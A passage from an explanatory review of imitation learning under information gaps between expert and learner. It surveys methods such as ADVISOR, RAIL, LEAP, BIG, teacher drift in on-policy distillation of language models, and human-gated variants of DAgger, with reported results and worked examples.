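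Imitating first and then learning from the reward can take a learner past a mediocre expert, but it may not fix this problem. The learner soon learns to avoid the three unlocked doors, since even a wrong code earns more than they do on average. But then it has to find the code by chance. If the code has four digits, a random guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, and every wrong guess earns the same 0, so the learner gets no hint of what to change. Imitation leaves it worse off, because it first has to unlearn the habit of opening the other doors.

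The experiments followed this pattern. Pure imitation had an average reward of −0.59, and combinations of imitation and reinforcement learning had −0.17. Reinforcement learning alone had 0 because the agent learned to avoid the bad doors but never found the code.

### Imitating only where the expert is predictable

Weihs and colleagues' own method, ADVISOR, earned 1 on this task. It copies the expert in states where the learner could in principle reproduce the expert's action, and learns from the reward elsewhere. To find out which states those are, it trains a second policy, the auxiliary policy $\pi_{\text{aux}}$, purely by imitation and with only the learner's observations. The learner then minimises

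$$w(s)\,L_{\text{imitation}} + (1-w(s))\,L_{\text{reward}}, \qquad w(s) = e^{-\alpha d(s)}$$

where $d(s)$ is the KL divergence between the expert's action probabilities and the auxiliary policy's, and the trainer sets $\alpha$. Daumé's joint objective has one weight on imitation for the whole task, whereas ADVISOR has a different weight in each state.

If the expert always takes the same action $a$ in a given state, the weight simplifies to

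$$w(s) = \pi_{\text{aux}}(a \mid o)^{\alpha}$$

At the four doors, the auxiliary policy can give the right door a probability of only 1/3, so with $\alpha = 4$ the weight on imitation is $(1/3)^4$, or about 1%. In a state where the auxiliary policy gives the expert's action a probability of 95%, the weight is 81%.

Reinforcement learning alone never found the code, so ADVISOR probably learned it from the expert. The code is the same in every attempt, so the expert's answers at the first door are predictable. The learner could still imitate those answers once the reward had steered it away from the other doors.

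ADVISOR also helped in simulated homes. Its success rate at reaching a given position was 88%, compared with 79% for reinforcement learning and 77% for imitation. When the task was to find an object of a given kind, ADVISOR was ahead early on, with 23% against 11% for reinforcement learning after a tenth of the training. By the end, reinforcement learning was slightly ahead, with 32% against 30%, and imitation reached only 14%. On this task, an expert with hidden information sped up learning without clearly improving the final result.

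ADVISOR can also work despite some bad advice. In a maze with rivers of lava, Weihs and colleagues made the expert answer at random whenever the learner got close to the goal. Versions of ADVISOR scored 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.02 for imitation alone and 0.74 for other combinations of imitation and reward. ADVISOR gives random answers little weight because they are unpredictable. It would copy an expert that was consistently wrong, because that expert's answers would be predictable.

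The simple formula has a weakness because it sets the weight for each state separately. Suppose the hidden rival is on the left 90% of the time, so the expert usually swerves right. With $\alpha = 4$, the weight on imitation is 66% when the expert swerves right and almost zero when it swerves left. Imitation therefore pushes the learner strongly towards swerving right, and only the reward discourages this in the other 10% of cases. Weihs and colleagues mention alternatives that compare the policies across all states that look the same to the learner.

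### Training an expert that the learner can follow

ADVISOR takes the expert as given, but if the expert is itself a trained policy, the trainer can change it. A2D (Warrington and colleagues, 2021) trains the expert and learner together so that the expert adapts to the learner. According to *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024), A2D does this by exposing the expert to the learner's own attempts during training.

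Messikommer and colleagues' method reduces the expert's reward wherever the learner would act differently. At each step, the expert earns

$$r(s,a) - D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_{\text{learner}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

so it has a reason to stay out of situations that the learner can't handle. A second term in the training moves the expert's action probabilities directly towards the learner's. Working out what the learner would do normally requires producing the camera image it would see, which is slow. The method therefore trains another network to predict the learner's action from the expert's own information, and uses images for only a sample of the steps.

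In a maze test, the expert could tell safe path squares from lava, but both looked the same to the learner. An expert trained without the penalty walked through the maze, and learners that copied it failed. With the penalty, the expert learned to walk around the maze, and its learner reached the goal in every test run. In another test, a drone had to avoid pillars. The expert received the distance to each pillar, while the learner had a camera with a limited field of view. With the penalty, the expert turned the drone to face the camera in the direction of flight, even though the expert didn't need the camera.

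The learner's success rate on the drone task was 46%, compared with 8% for DAgger and 5% for cloning, although every expert succeeded more than 98% of the time. Much of this improvement came from having the expert and the learner share the last layers of their networks, which gave a 38% success rate even when the expert didn't adapt. The results come from three training runs and varied considerably between them, so they are weak evidence for the penalty itself. In a third task, a robot arm had to open a drawer without blocking the camera's view of the handle. The paper's text reports 77% for this task against 47% for DAgger, but a table reports 88% against 34%.

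*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) goes further and tries to stop the expert from using hidden information at all. The method trains two encoders, networks that turn an observation into a list of numbers, one for what the expert sees and one for what the learner sees. Training pushes the encoders to produce nearly identical lists for the same state and different lists for different states, so the lists can keep only information that both the expert and the learner have. A single policy learns from rewards using the expert's encoder, and the trainer swaps in the learner's encoder to deploy it.

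The table compares the learners' results on four simulated tasks. The first three columns are success rates and the last is a total reward. The experts used for cloning and DAgger succeeded every time on the first three tasks and scored 2,187 on the fourth.

| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% | −268 |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
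| Messikommer and colleagues' method | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |
| Reinforcement learning, no expert | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |

In Corners, the agent starts in the middle of a 9-by-9 grid, and only the expert knows which corner is the target. Cloning succeeds about a quarter of the time, the same rate as guessing one corner. Visiting all four corners takes at most 28 moves, and the limit is 60, so a policy that searches can always succeed. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the learners the expert's information in all four tasks, cloning, DAgger and the other methods matched the expert or came close, which confirms that missing information had caused the failures.

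RAIL depends on keeping the reward from influencing the encoders. When Mammadov and colleagues allowed it to, the encodings again contained hidden information, and the success rate in Corners fell to 28%. In the normal version, a network trained to guess the target corner from the expert's encoded observations was right 25% of the time, no better than chance.

In the two simplest tasks, reinforcement learning without an expert performed perfectly, so imitating an expert that had information the learner lacked made the result worse. RAIL outperformed reinforcement learning only in the two tasks with richer observations. It requires paired observations, one for the expert and one for the learner, from the same moments, and it can't use an existing expert, such as a person or a planning program.

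### Limiting what the expert knows or reveals

When the expert is a language model, its instructions can include hidden information and a request not to reveal it. *Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) uses this in LEAP, a form of DAgger. The learner was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the expert was GPT-4o, a stronger model. One task was a text game set in a house, where a typical goal is to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. The expert knew where everything was. If the learner was searching every drawer for a phone that was on a desk, the expert might advise it to try the desks first because phones are often there. The learner can apply that advice in a different house.

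The theory behind LEAP adapts the recoverability bound. In terms of costs, it becomes

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT(\epsilon + \gamma_N)$$

where $\gamma_N$ is the regret, as before, and $\epsilon$ is the average difference between the expert's action probabilities and those of the best policy available to the learner, over the states of whichever policy makes this difference largest. Giving the expert more information lowers its own cost $J(\pi^*)$ but may raise $\epsilon$. Suppose a task has 30 decisions, $u = 5$ and the regret is negligible. A fully informed expert with a cost of 2 and $\epsilon = 0.1$ gives a limit of 17. A less informed one with a cost of 5 and $\epsilon = 0.02$ gives a limit of 8.

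Choudhury and Sodhi tested this by telling the expert to use the hidden information to five different degrees. Before this training, the learner completed 66% of the games. After one round, it completed 73% with the expert that used the information least, 91% with the middle one and only 5% with the one that used it most. That last expert chose correct actions but justified them with facts the learner could not know.

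After further rounds with a restrained expert, the learner completed 92% of the games, while GPT-4o without the hidden information completed 66%. The learner also reached 92% when its expert was another copy of Llama 3 with access to the hidden information, so in this game the information mattered more than the expert's greater ability. Choudhury and Sodhi caution that other tasks may need a stronger expert to use the information.

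A planning program's demonstrations can't depend on information the program was never given. In *Racing the Clock*, Meher, He and colleagues (2026) compared two planners as experts for a robot that had to find as many objects of one kind, such as chairs, as possible within a fixed number of steps. The object-level planner had the location of every object and only had to choose an efficient route. The room-level planner had information about the rooms it had entered, what was visible through doorways, and what similar rooms in other buildings tended to contain. The learner was a navigation model that took video and a written countdown of the remaining steps as input, and it trained on recordings of one planner or the other.

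| Steps allowed | Object-level planner | Its learner | Room-level planner | Its learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 91.3% | 28.3% | 45.7% | 31.6% |
| 400 | 99.8% | 45.0% | 91.6% | 58.0% |
| 800 | 100.0% | 58.6% | 97.1% | 64.5% |
| 2,000 | 100.0% | 65.5% | 98.0% | 72.7% |

The figures are the average share of reachable objects found in 100 test runs. The better planner produced the worse learner at every step limit, as the full-information expert did in the clinic. With 150 steps, knowing the objects' locations doubled the planner's score, but its learner found only 28.3%, the same as the navigation model before training.

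Missing information is a plausible explanation, but the study doesn't isolate its effect, because the planners also differed in whether they planned from object to object or from room to room, and in how they carried out their plans. The margins of error for the learners are about 7 percentage points either way, so the difference is clearest with 400 steps. A third planner, which headed for the nearest unexplored area, found 94% of the objects in 2,000 steps, and its learner found 68.5%. In Meher and colleagues' study, the learners trained on two weaker experts therefore did better over the longest runs than the learner trained on the strongest one.

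### Learning to find out what the expert already knew

If an expert never needs to search, its behaviour contains no examples of searching. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a fruit-picking robot. A person can feel whether a fruit is ripe, so they never turn it around to look at the other side. A robot with only a camera should do this when the ripeness is unclear, but the person's demonstrations don't show it.

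The main example has two doors, one with gold behind it (a reward of 10) and one with a tiger (a reward of -100). The agent can listen for the tiger before choosing, which lowers its reward by 1 each time. The expert knows where the tiger is, so it opens the right door without listening. An agent that copies the expert doesn't listen either, but it doesn't know where the tiger is, so it opens a door at random and gets $(10-100)/2 = -45$ on average. If listening always reveals the tiger, an agent that listens once before choosing gets 9.

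With less reliable hearing, the agent has to decide when it has listened enough. Suppose it hears correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door after one sound has an expected reward of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$, so it should listen again. If the second sound agrees with the first, the agent can be 97% sure, and the expected reward of opening the door rises to 6.7.

Vuorio and colleagues' method, BIG, makes this kind of calculation without access to the true reward. It infers from the expert's behaviour which outcomes the expert wants, such as reaching the gold. The trainer adds an assumption about how large the penalty for exploring is. BIG then looks for the policy with the best expected result, given what the agent knows and could still find out.

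The first step has to account for the expert's hidden knowledge. If a driver takes a bumpy detour nine times out of ten because the good road is closed, an observer who doesn't know about the closure would conclude that the driver prefers bumpy roads. In a small experiment with this structure, BIG recovered a reward that led to good behaviour only when it took the hidden fact into account.

The result also depends on the penalty assumed for exploring. In the tiger task, agents found the gold more often as this penalty shrank, but when exploring was assumed to be as rewarding as the gold, some never stopped listening. In a larger grid, a middle range of assumed penalties worked about as well as a reward written by hand.

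BIG is the only method here that needs neither the true reward nor a different expert, but it does need a simulator, a list of the states where exploring is allowed, and a way to infer the hidden facts from what happens. In their experiments, Vuorio and colleagues supplied the list themselves and used exact models for the hidden facts, but a trainer would rarely have either for a real robot.

### When no available policy matches the expert

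A learner that sees everything may still be unable to act like the expert. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury et al., 2025) separates three sources of error in imitation. The training algorithm may fail to find the best policy available to the learner, the expert may have provided too few examples, and the learner may have no policy that matches the expert's, which is called misspecification. Better algorithms and more data reduce the first two errors but not the third. Misspecification can occur because the learner's network is too limited or because a robot's body can't move the way a human demonstrator does.

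A learner that cannot reproduce what the expert does has to make some mistakes, so it matters which ones. Suppose a small network learning to drive can master either a long straight or a hairpin beside a ditch, but not both. One version disagrees with the expert on 10 decisions along the straight, each with a penalty of 0.1. The other disagrees on 2 decisions at the hairpin, each with a penalty of 50. DAgger selects the second version because it has fewer disagreements, although its total penalty is 100 instead of 1. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues conclude that the learner must try the task itself to find out which of its unavoidable mistakes carry large penalties.

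Espinosa-Dice and colleagues study a family of methods that infer a reward from the expert's recordings and then have the learner practise for that reward. To save time, the learner starts practising from states in the recordings. This works less well if the learner can't do what the expert does. A humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never be able to get to the halfway point. A robot arm might bring a peg close to a hole as the expert does, but lack the sense of touch to insert it. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add starting states that the learner is more likely to be able to reach, taken from other data such as recordings of less skilled robots. They prove that this helps if the added states cover the ones that the learner's best policy would visit, and report better results in simulated control and locomotion tasks.

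They also prove that misspecification doesn't have to make learning from recordings hopeless. Their algorithm STILE compares how often each candidate policy would visit each state and take each action with how often the expert does. If $H$ is the effective length of the task and $d^\pi$ is this distribution for policy $\pi$, the learner falls short of the expert by at most

$$3H \min_{\pi}\lVert d^{\pi} - d^{\pi^*}\rVert_1$$

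plus a term that shrinks as the number of recordings grows. If $H = 100$ and the closest policy has a distance of 0.02, the first term is 6 however many recordings there are. STILE has to know exactly what every action leads to, so it shows what is possible in theory and isn't a practical method.

### Why answers about value may not help

An expert that returns the value of each action shows the learner which mistakes do the most harm. This helps a great deal if the expert's policy is among the learner's candidates. For that case, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* gives a proof for AggreVaTe in which the amount of data grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, so going from a thousand candidates to a million only doubles it.

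The same work describes a task where that condition does not hold and the expert's answers save the learner nothing. The learner makes a long series of left or right turns and arrives at one of a huge number of places. At one secret place, a certain action immediately earns a reward of 1. From every other place, the learner moves to a random final state, where it earns 1 only if it presses the correct one of two buttons. The correct button varies between final states, and the expert knows it for each one.

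The expert can earn 1 whichever way it turns, so when the learner asks about a turn, the answer is 1 for both left and right. These answers are correct, but they assume that the expert will press the button at the end. Each of the learner's candidate policies follows a fixed series of turns, and one of these policies leads to the secret place and earns 1. To find it, the learner has to check the possible places one at a time or learn the buttons for all the final states. With 20 decisions, there can be more than 260,000 places to check and about a million buttons to learn.

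The learner in this task has a policy that does as well as the expert, but the values don't show where the learner could do equally well, because they describe what the expert could achieve from each state. Similarly, the short road between two cliffs looks safe because the expert could drive it safely, even if the learner could not.

This is a worst case that depends on an artificial task and on what the oracle returns, and the proof is only a sketch. If the expert took the secret route, a single recording would show the learner where to go, but no number of answers about the values of the turns would.

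### What the learner has to represent

OVI, Viano and colleagues' algorithm for choosing among candidate value functions, requires the learner to be able to represent the expert's value function, but not the expert's policy.

| Method | What it gets from the expert | What the learner must be able to represent | What the theory promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | An action in each state it reaches | A policy close to the expert's | Extra cost in proportion to the remaining disagreement |
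| AggreVaTe | The value of actions | The expert's policy | Data needs that grow slowly with the number of candidate policies |
| Any method with the same answers | The value of actions | Not the expert's policy | No saving in the worst case |
| STILE | Recordings | A policy with similar states and actions to the expert's | A shortfall in proportion to the distance |
| OVI | An action | The expert's value function | A guarantee that holds even if the expert isn't optimal |

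The results for AggreVaTe and OVI are compatible. The AggreVaTe result seems to imply that learning is hopeless when the policy class excludes the expert. OVI doesn't require the class to include the expert's policy, but it assumes that the learner can represent the expert's value function, which can be just as demanding. In the button task, that function has to encode the right button for every final state, so a learner that can represent it can represent what the expert knows.

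OVI's assumption also fails when the learner is missing information. At the blind bend, the value of swerving left depends on where the rival is, so no function of the picture alone can give the right value in both cases. The learner has to get the missing information, learn to look for it or do without it, whereas a different kind of network may help a learner that lacks capacity.

### Small language models and strong teachers

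In Choudhury and Sodhi's experiments on writing commands for a computer's file system, the learner's size mattered a lot. With GPT-4o as the expert, one round of corrections raised a learner with 8 billion parameters from 41% to 50% of tasks solved, and one with 70 billion from 60% to 72%. GPT-4o solved 71% without the hidden information, so only the larger learner caught up with it.

A stronger teacher can be the worse choice for a small model. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that models with up to about 3 billion parameters don't consistently benefit from fine-tuning on long chains of reasoning or on the reasoning of larger models. They often learned more from shorter, simpler reasoning or from a smaller teacher. A mixture of long and short examples, or of examples from large and small teachers, worked better than either kind alone.

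Limited capacity is the natural explanation, but compounding errors could also contribute, because fine-tuning on a teacher's text is behaviour cloning. A small model has more chances to go wrong when it copies a long argument than when it copies a short one. Comparing the same teachers under on-policy distillation would help separate the two explanations, because the learner would then get the teacher's feedback on its own text.

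## When the learner's mistakes take the expert out of its depth

DAgger covers the states missing from a clone's training data, but only by asking the expert about situations it may never have met. If the expert fails in those situations, like the autopilot that spins on wet grass, the learner trains on bad answers. Song and Zheng point out that asking the expert about the learner's states improves on cloning when the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. In the guarantees, this condition appears as a low recoverability $u$.

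A learner's disagreement with the expert can keep falling during training while its task results stall well below the expert's, or even get worse. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) reports that in on-policy distillation, the KL divergence between learner and expert fell during training, but so did the learner's accuracy on problems it had not trained on. If the expert were merely mediocre, the learner's results would instead level off near the expert's score.

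### Finishing what the learner began

The takeover test is easy to run with language models, because an expert can continue any text. In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had learners answer problems from five mathematics competitions. The researchers cut off each answer after a certain fraction of its length, had the expert finish it, and checked the final result.

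They tested two pairs of models. In one, the expert was Qwen3-4B and the learner was Qwen3-4B-Base, a model of the same size with less training. In the other, both models came from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, and the expert had 7 billion parameters to the learner's 1.5 billion. The columns give the share of the answer that the learner had written before the cut:

| Who finishes the answer | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
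|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.0% | 32.8% | 28.9% | 24.8% | 22.4% |
| Its learner | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 46.6% | 40.3% | 37.1% | 37.7% | 36.5% |
| Its learner | 29.6% | 29.6% | 29.6% | 29.6% | 29.6% |

The learners' rows don't change, because a learner that finishes its own answers is answering as usual. An expert that scored no higher than the learner would have nothing to teach it. Qwen3-4B leads its learner by 48.5 points when it writes the whole answer itself, by 20 points when the learner has already written a quarter of it, and by 10 points when it takes over near the end.

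These averages include partial answers that the learner would have finished correctly on its own. If the experts also finished all of those correctly, then with 90% of the answer already written, Qwen3-4B correctly finished only about 11% of the rest, and the DeepSeek expert about 10%.

In *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied self-distillation, where one model acts as both learner and expert, and the expert copy also receives a reference solution. They sampled answers to problems from four mathematics datasets, sorted them into correct and incorrect, and had the expert continue them from different points. The expert's accuracy fell markedly when it continued from later points in incorrect answers, but stayed stable or even rose when it did so in correct ones.

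Some of that contrast is unavoidable, since a long piece of a correct answer contains most of the solution. The drop on incorrect attempts is more surprising, because the expert was given the reference solution and increasingly failed to use it.

A long beginning might also be harder to continue, no matter who wrote it. Zhang and colleagues did not test the experts on beginnings the experts had written themselves, so they can't rule this out. *O$^2$PD* (2026) provides a partial check, with a learner that solved 73.8% of a set of mathematics problems alone and an expert that solved 85.8%. The expert did worse when continuing longer beginnings written by the learner, but the learner did better when continuing longer beginnings written by the expert, so length alone doesn't seem to explain the expert's decline.

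The expert may also struggle when earlier steps are unfamiliar rather than wrong. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) kept the expert fixed and varied which model wrote the earlier rounds in tasks with several rounds of interaction. The learner did best when the expert's own model had written them. Using a larger or stronger model to write them made the learner worse, presumably because the expert was less familiar with that model's way of working.

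### Teacher drift

*Knowing When to Teach* (Cho, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) calls it "teacher drift" when an expert stops correcting the learner's error and starts continuing it. In the paper's example, a learner solving a geometry problem in Korean keeps writing that a regular dodecagon has 10 sides. The expert is the same model, given a reference solution. At the 36th and 180th tokens, where the learner writes the 0 of "10", the expert predicts a 2, making 12. At the 314th token, the expert also predicts 0.

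A likely reason is that a language model bases each prediction on all the text so far. By the 314th token, that text has repeatedly given the number of sides as ten, so a consistent continuation would repeat that number.

To find out how common this is, Cho and colleagues compared the probabilities that the expert and the learner gave to the learner's own words. With $y_s$ for the token at position $s$, they computed

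$$C_t = \exp\left(\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\log\frac{\pi^*(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})}{\pi_\theta(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})}\right)$$

$C_t$ is 0.5 if the expert typically gives the learner's tokens half the probability that the learner does, and 1 if it typically gives them the same probability. $C_t$ generally rose towards 1 as the answers got longer, and it rose earlier in languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Swahili.

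They also ran the takeover test on problems that the expert could solve alone but the learner had got wrong. As the learner's beginning got longer, the expert solved fewer of these problems, while also agreeing with the learner more.

A small calculation shows how close agreement can go together with wrong answers. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, the learner writes one wrong number at token 36, and it agrees with the expert everywhere else. The disagreement rate is 0.1%, which looks excellent. But after token 36 the learner does what the expert would do, so it recovers only if the expert would. Let a wrong final answer cost 1. If the expert never recovers from this mistake, then $u = 1$ and the recoverability bound adds

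$$uT\epsilon = 1 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1$$

so it allows the learner to fail every time. An expert that recovered nine times out of ten would bring the learner's failure rate down to 10% with exactly the same disagreement.

The training data are just as lopsided, because token 36 is the only one where the expert sees a correct prefix and corrects the wrong number itself. Its answers at the 964 later tokens show how to continue after the mistake, and if the expert has drifted, they train the learner to build on the mistake. Because the loss averages over all the tokens, the learner can reduce it a great deal without fixing token 36.

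Still, training on the learner's own text can work better. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) compared training runs that differed only in who wrote the beginnings of the texts. Models trained with the learner's beginnings were 1.8 points more accurate on average, and 3.55 points more accurate after training on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, but they needed much more computation to reach a given accuracy. These results favour being more selective about the expert's advice, or improving it, over abandoning the learner's states.

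### Using the expert only where it is reliable

Wang and colleagues' method uses the expert's advice on all of a correct attempt but only on the early part of a failed one. To decide where to stop, they track how uncertain the expert is about the next token, averaged from the start of the answer. At first, the curves for correct and failed attempts are nearly the same. After they cross for the last time, the expert is more uncertain on failed attempts. In the main experiments, this put the limit at 100 tokens, while answers can run to thousands.

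The method also uses forward KL divergence on correct attempts and reverse KL on failed ones. On three sets of competition problems, it raised average accuracy over ordinary self-distillation from 42.3% to 44.4% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 62.6% to 64.9% for one with 4 billion, and from 63.7% to 66.4% for one with 8 billion. Removing the limit, or applying it to correct attempts too, made the results worse. A rival method that cuts every attempt short, correct or not, did no better than ordinary self-distillation at any of the three sizes.

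The effect of training on only the early part of a failed attempt can carry over to the rest. *O$^2$PD* found that when a learner trained only on the beginnings of its answers, its agreement with the expert also rose in the later parts.

The method needs a program that can mark the final answers, and the learner still has to write each answer in full before the program can mark it. Training on mathematics also lowered the models' scores on a coding benchmark by 1.0 to 8.2 points, depending on the model, though ordinary self-distillation lowered them by 8.0 to 13.9.

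TOPSD, a method from Cho and colleagues, checks the expert directly. It looks for the point in each attempt where $C_t$ rises above a threshold and stays there for a set number of tokens, then has the expert finish the answer from there. If the result is correct, the learner trains on the expert's advice up to that point. Otherwise, the method skips the attempt. Unlike TGOPD's check, this one starts from the learner's own text.

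On hard problems in ten languages, TOPSD was 1.1 to 2.6 points more accurate than the best competing method. The largest gain was for the model with 8 billion parameters. Ordinary self-distillation had left that model at 22.4%, exactly where it started, and TOPSD brought it to 25.1%. With the smallest model, they also tested the parts of the method separately:

| What the learner trained on | Accuracy |
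|---|---|
| Whole attempts | 9.95% |
| Early parts of all attempts | 10.76% |
| Early parts, only where the expert failed the check | 10.21% |
| Early parts, only where the expert passed the check | 11.60% |

Cutting the attempts short and checking the expert contribute about equally. The check requires one extra answer from the expert for each attempt, on problems with known solutions. The average cut came 7–10% of the way through an attempt, so the method discards most of what the learner writes. In languages with plenty of training data, where the expert drifts later, the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than under ordinary self-distillation.

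*Pass the Baton* (2026) mentions further remedies that change the text. In one, the expert rewrites the learner's answers before training. In another, the two models take turns writing each answer, switching based on how well their predictions match.

### Training the expert on the learner's beginnings

Zhang and colleagues change the expert and keep the learner's training the same. Their method, SPTA (Student-Prefix Teacher Adaptation), has the learner write answers to the training problems, then cuts each answer at a random point between 1% and 90% of its length. The expert practises finishing these partial answers by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct final answer. It isn't rewarded for agreeing with the learner, so it can reject what the learner wrote. After this, ordinary on-policy distillation begins with the improved expert.

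With half of the answer already written, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 28.9% to 49.9%, and with 90% written, it rose from 22.4% to 47.7%. The original and improved experts continued the same beginnings, so the improved one serves as the stronger driver in the takeover test. Its higher accuracy shows that many of the attempts could still be recovered when the original expert took over. The DeepSeek expert improved less, from 36.5% to 43.8% with 90% written.

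The learners improved too. The table gives their average accuracy after distillation from each version of the expert. As a control, some experts had the same amount of extra reinforcement learning, but on whole problems.

| Expert | Learner before distillation | Original expert | Expert with extra training on whole problems | Expert trained with SPTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 31.5% | 32.0% | 35.3% |
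| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 29.6% | 30.2% | 32.4% | 33.2% |
| JustRL, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 42.0% | not tested | 42.8% |

For Qwen3-4B, nearly all the gain came from practising on the learner's beginnings. For the DeepSeek expert, extra training of either kind helped. Its original version had taught the learner almost nothing, although it scored 17 points higher on whole problems. The JustRL expert is a version of its learner improved by reinforcement learning. Its gain of 0.8 points could be chance, because Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the runs.

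Training Qwen3-4B on the learner's beginnings lowered its accuracy when solving problems by itself from 61.0% to 54.4%, but made it a better teacher. SPTA also needs a full round of reinforcement learning before distillation can start, and the beginnings go out of date as the learner improves. A second round with fresh beginnings raised the first learner to 36.6%, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether using the same computing power for longer distillation would have achieved more. They also leave open whether an expert prepared for one learner is any better for another.

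*How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) supports the main finding on eight benchmarks. Extra reinforcement learning on whole problems raised an expert's accuracy at completing learners' partial solutions by only 0.5 points, to 54.2%. An expert that had practised on such partial solutions scored a further 0.9 to 4.3 points higher, depending on their length, but was worse at solving problems from the start.

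### Why people label badly

People also give worse answers in states the learner has reached, partly because of how DAgger collects those answers. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues describe this problem in *HG-DAgger* (2018). People steer by reacting to how the car responds, but when the learner is driving and the person only provides labels, turning the wheel has no effect. A driver who turns into a bend and sees no response may turn further, and each exaggerated angle goes into the dataset as the expert's answer.

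DAgger can also let the human expert make some of the decisions, but control then switches at random between the expert and the learner. In a car, the steering wheel responds at one moment and not the next, which feels to the expert like a delay. People change how they steer when they sense a delay, and they often overcorrect. Kelly and colleagues compare this to the oscillations that pilots can cause when their corrections keep overshooting. Switching control can even make the car unstable when the expert and the learner would each keep it stable alone.

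A larger share of control for the person improves the labels, but it also hides more of the learner's mistakes.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, add that people find it hard to judge the right action in a state they would never have reached themselves, unless they can try actions out. How much this matters depends on the task. In Ross and colleagues' kart experiment, the human player labelled pictures while the learner steered, and the learner still stopped falling off the track.

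### Letting the person take over

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the learner drives until a human expert judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The expert then takes over, brings the vehicle back to safety and returns control. Only the expert's actions during these recoveries go into the dataset, so every label comes from someone who was driving at the time.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between parked cars. All the learners started from the same cloned policy, trained on 10,000 human actions, and then trained for five more rounds of about 2,000 actions each. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in the later rounds. Under DAgger, the human driver's share of control had fallen from 85% to 44% by the fifth round, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent delay made the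 labels worse.

Kelly and colleagues also used a real car, with a simulated road and obstacles. In equal amounts of test driving, the clone left the road six times and collided once, the DAgger learner left the road once and collided once, and the HG-DAgger learner did neither. The researchers warn that this is too little driving to be conclusive.

The person has to watch constantly, react quickly, and take over at the right moment. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) identifies the timing of takeovers as a key influence on the quality of the data and on how much the learner improves.

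### Letting the robot ask

ThriftyDAgger relieves the person of watching by having the robot request help. It does so in two kinds of state. A state is novel if several copies of the learner, trained on different samples of the data, disagree about what to do. It is risky if the learner is unlikely to finish the task from there. The measure of risk is

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat{Q}(s,a)$$

where $\hat{Q}$ is an estimate of the chance of success, with later successes counting for less. A robot that has wedged a ring against the side of a peg may have seen this situation many times, so the state is risky but not novel. The trainer sets a budget, such as 1% of decisions, and the robot asks for help when either measure is higher than in 99% of the states it has visited. It takes control back when its own action would be close to the person's and the risk is low again.

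The main test was to put a ring over a peg in simulation. After training, the learners worked without help:

| Method | Successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger without the novelty measure | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger without the risk measure | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 |

The comparison slightly favors ThriftyDAgger because it collected more human actions. In successful training attempts, the person took an average of 44 actions under ThriftyDAgger and 20 under HG-DAgger, though ThriftyDAgger involved fewer separate interventions. On a real robot that had to route a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference too small to mean much.

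In one study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots and played a card-matching game between requests for help. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, even though participants using HG-DAgger watched the robots full time and had no game to play. SafeDAgger, an older method that asks for help when it predicts that the robot's action will differ from the person's, interrupted people almost three times as often as ThriftyDAgger, and its robots completed an average of 3.0 tasks.

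*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) uses the expert's runs to compute a "tube" before training, a region for each moment of the task that should contain the states the expert would be in. The learner may act differently from the expert as long as it stays well inside the tube, and the expert takes over if it strays too far from the centre. In simulated balancing and walking tasks with trained networks as experts, control switched between learner and expert far less often than with LazyDAgger, a version of SafeDAgger designed to reduce switching. The method is sensitive to the tube's width. If the tube is too narrow, the expert does nearly everything and the method turns into cloning, but if it is too wide, training ends before the learner is good.

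*ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of shared steering. When the robot is uncertain, it shows a person its plan, such as where to pick up an object. The person can approve the plan, demonstrate a better one, or relabel it as the right way to carry out a different instruction. This works for robots with ready-made skills such as grasping, where a person can judge a whole action before it happens, but not for continuous steering.

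### Adding noise to demonstrations

Another way to record recoveries is to disturb the expert. A method called DART adds random noise to the controls while a person demonstrates the task, so the person has to keep correcting small errors but stays in charge throughout. Pomerleau's shifted road pictures served the same purpose, but a formula supplied the corrections.

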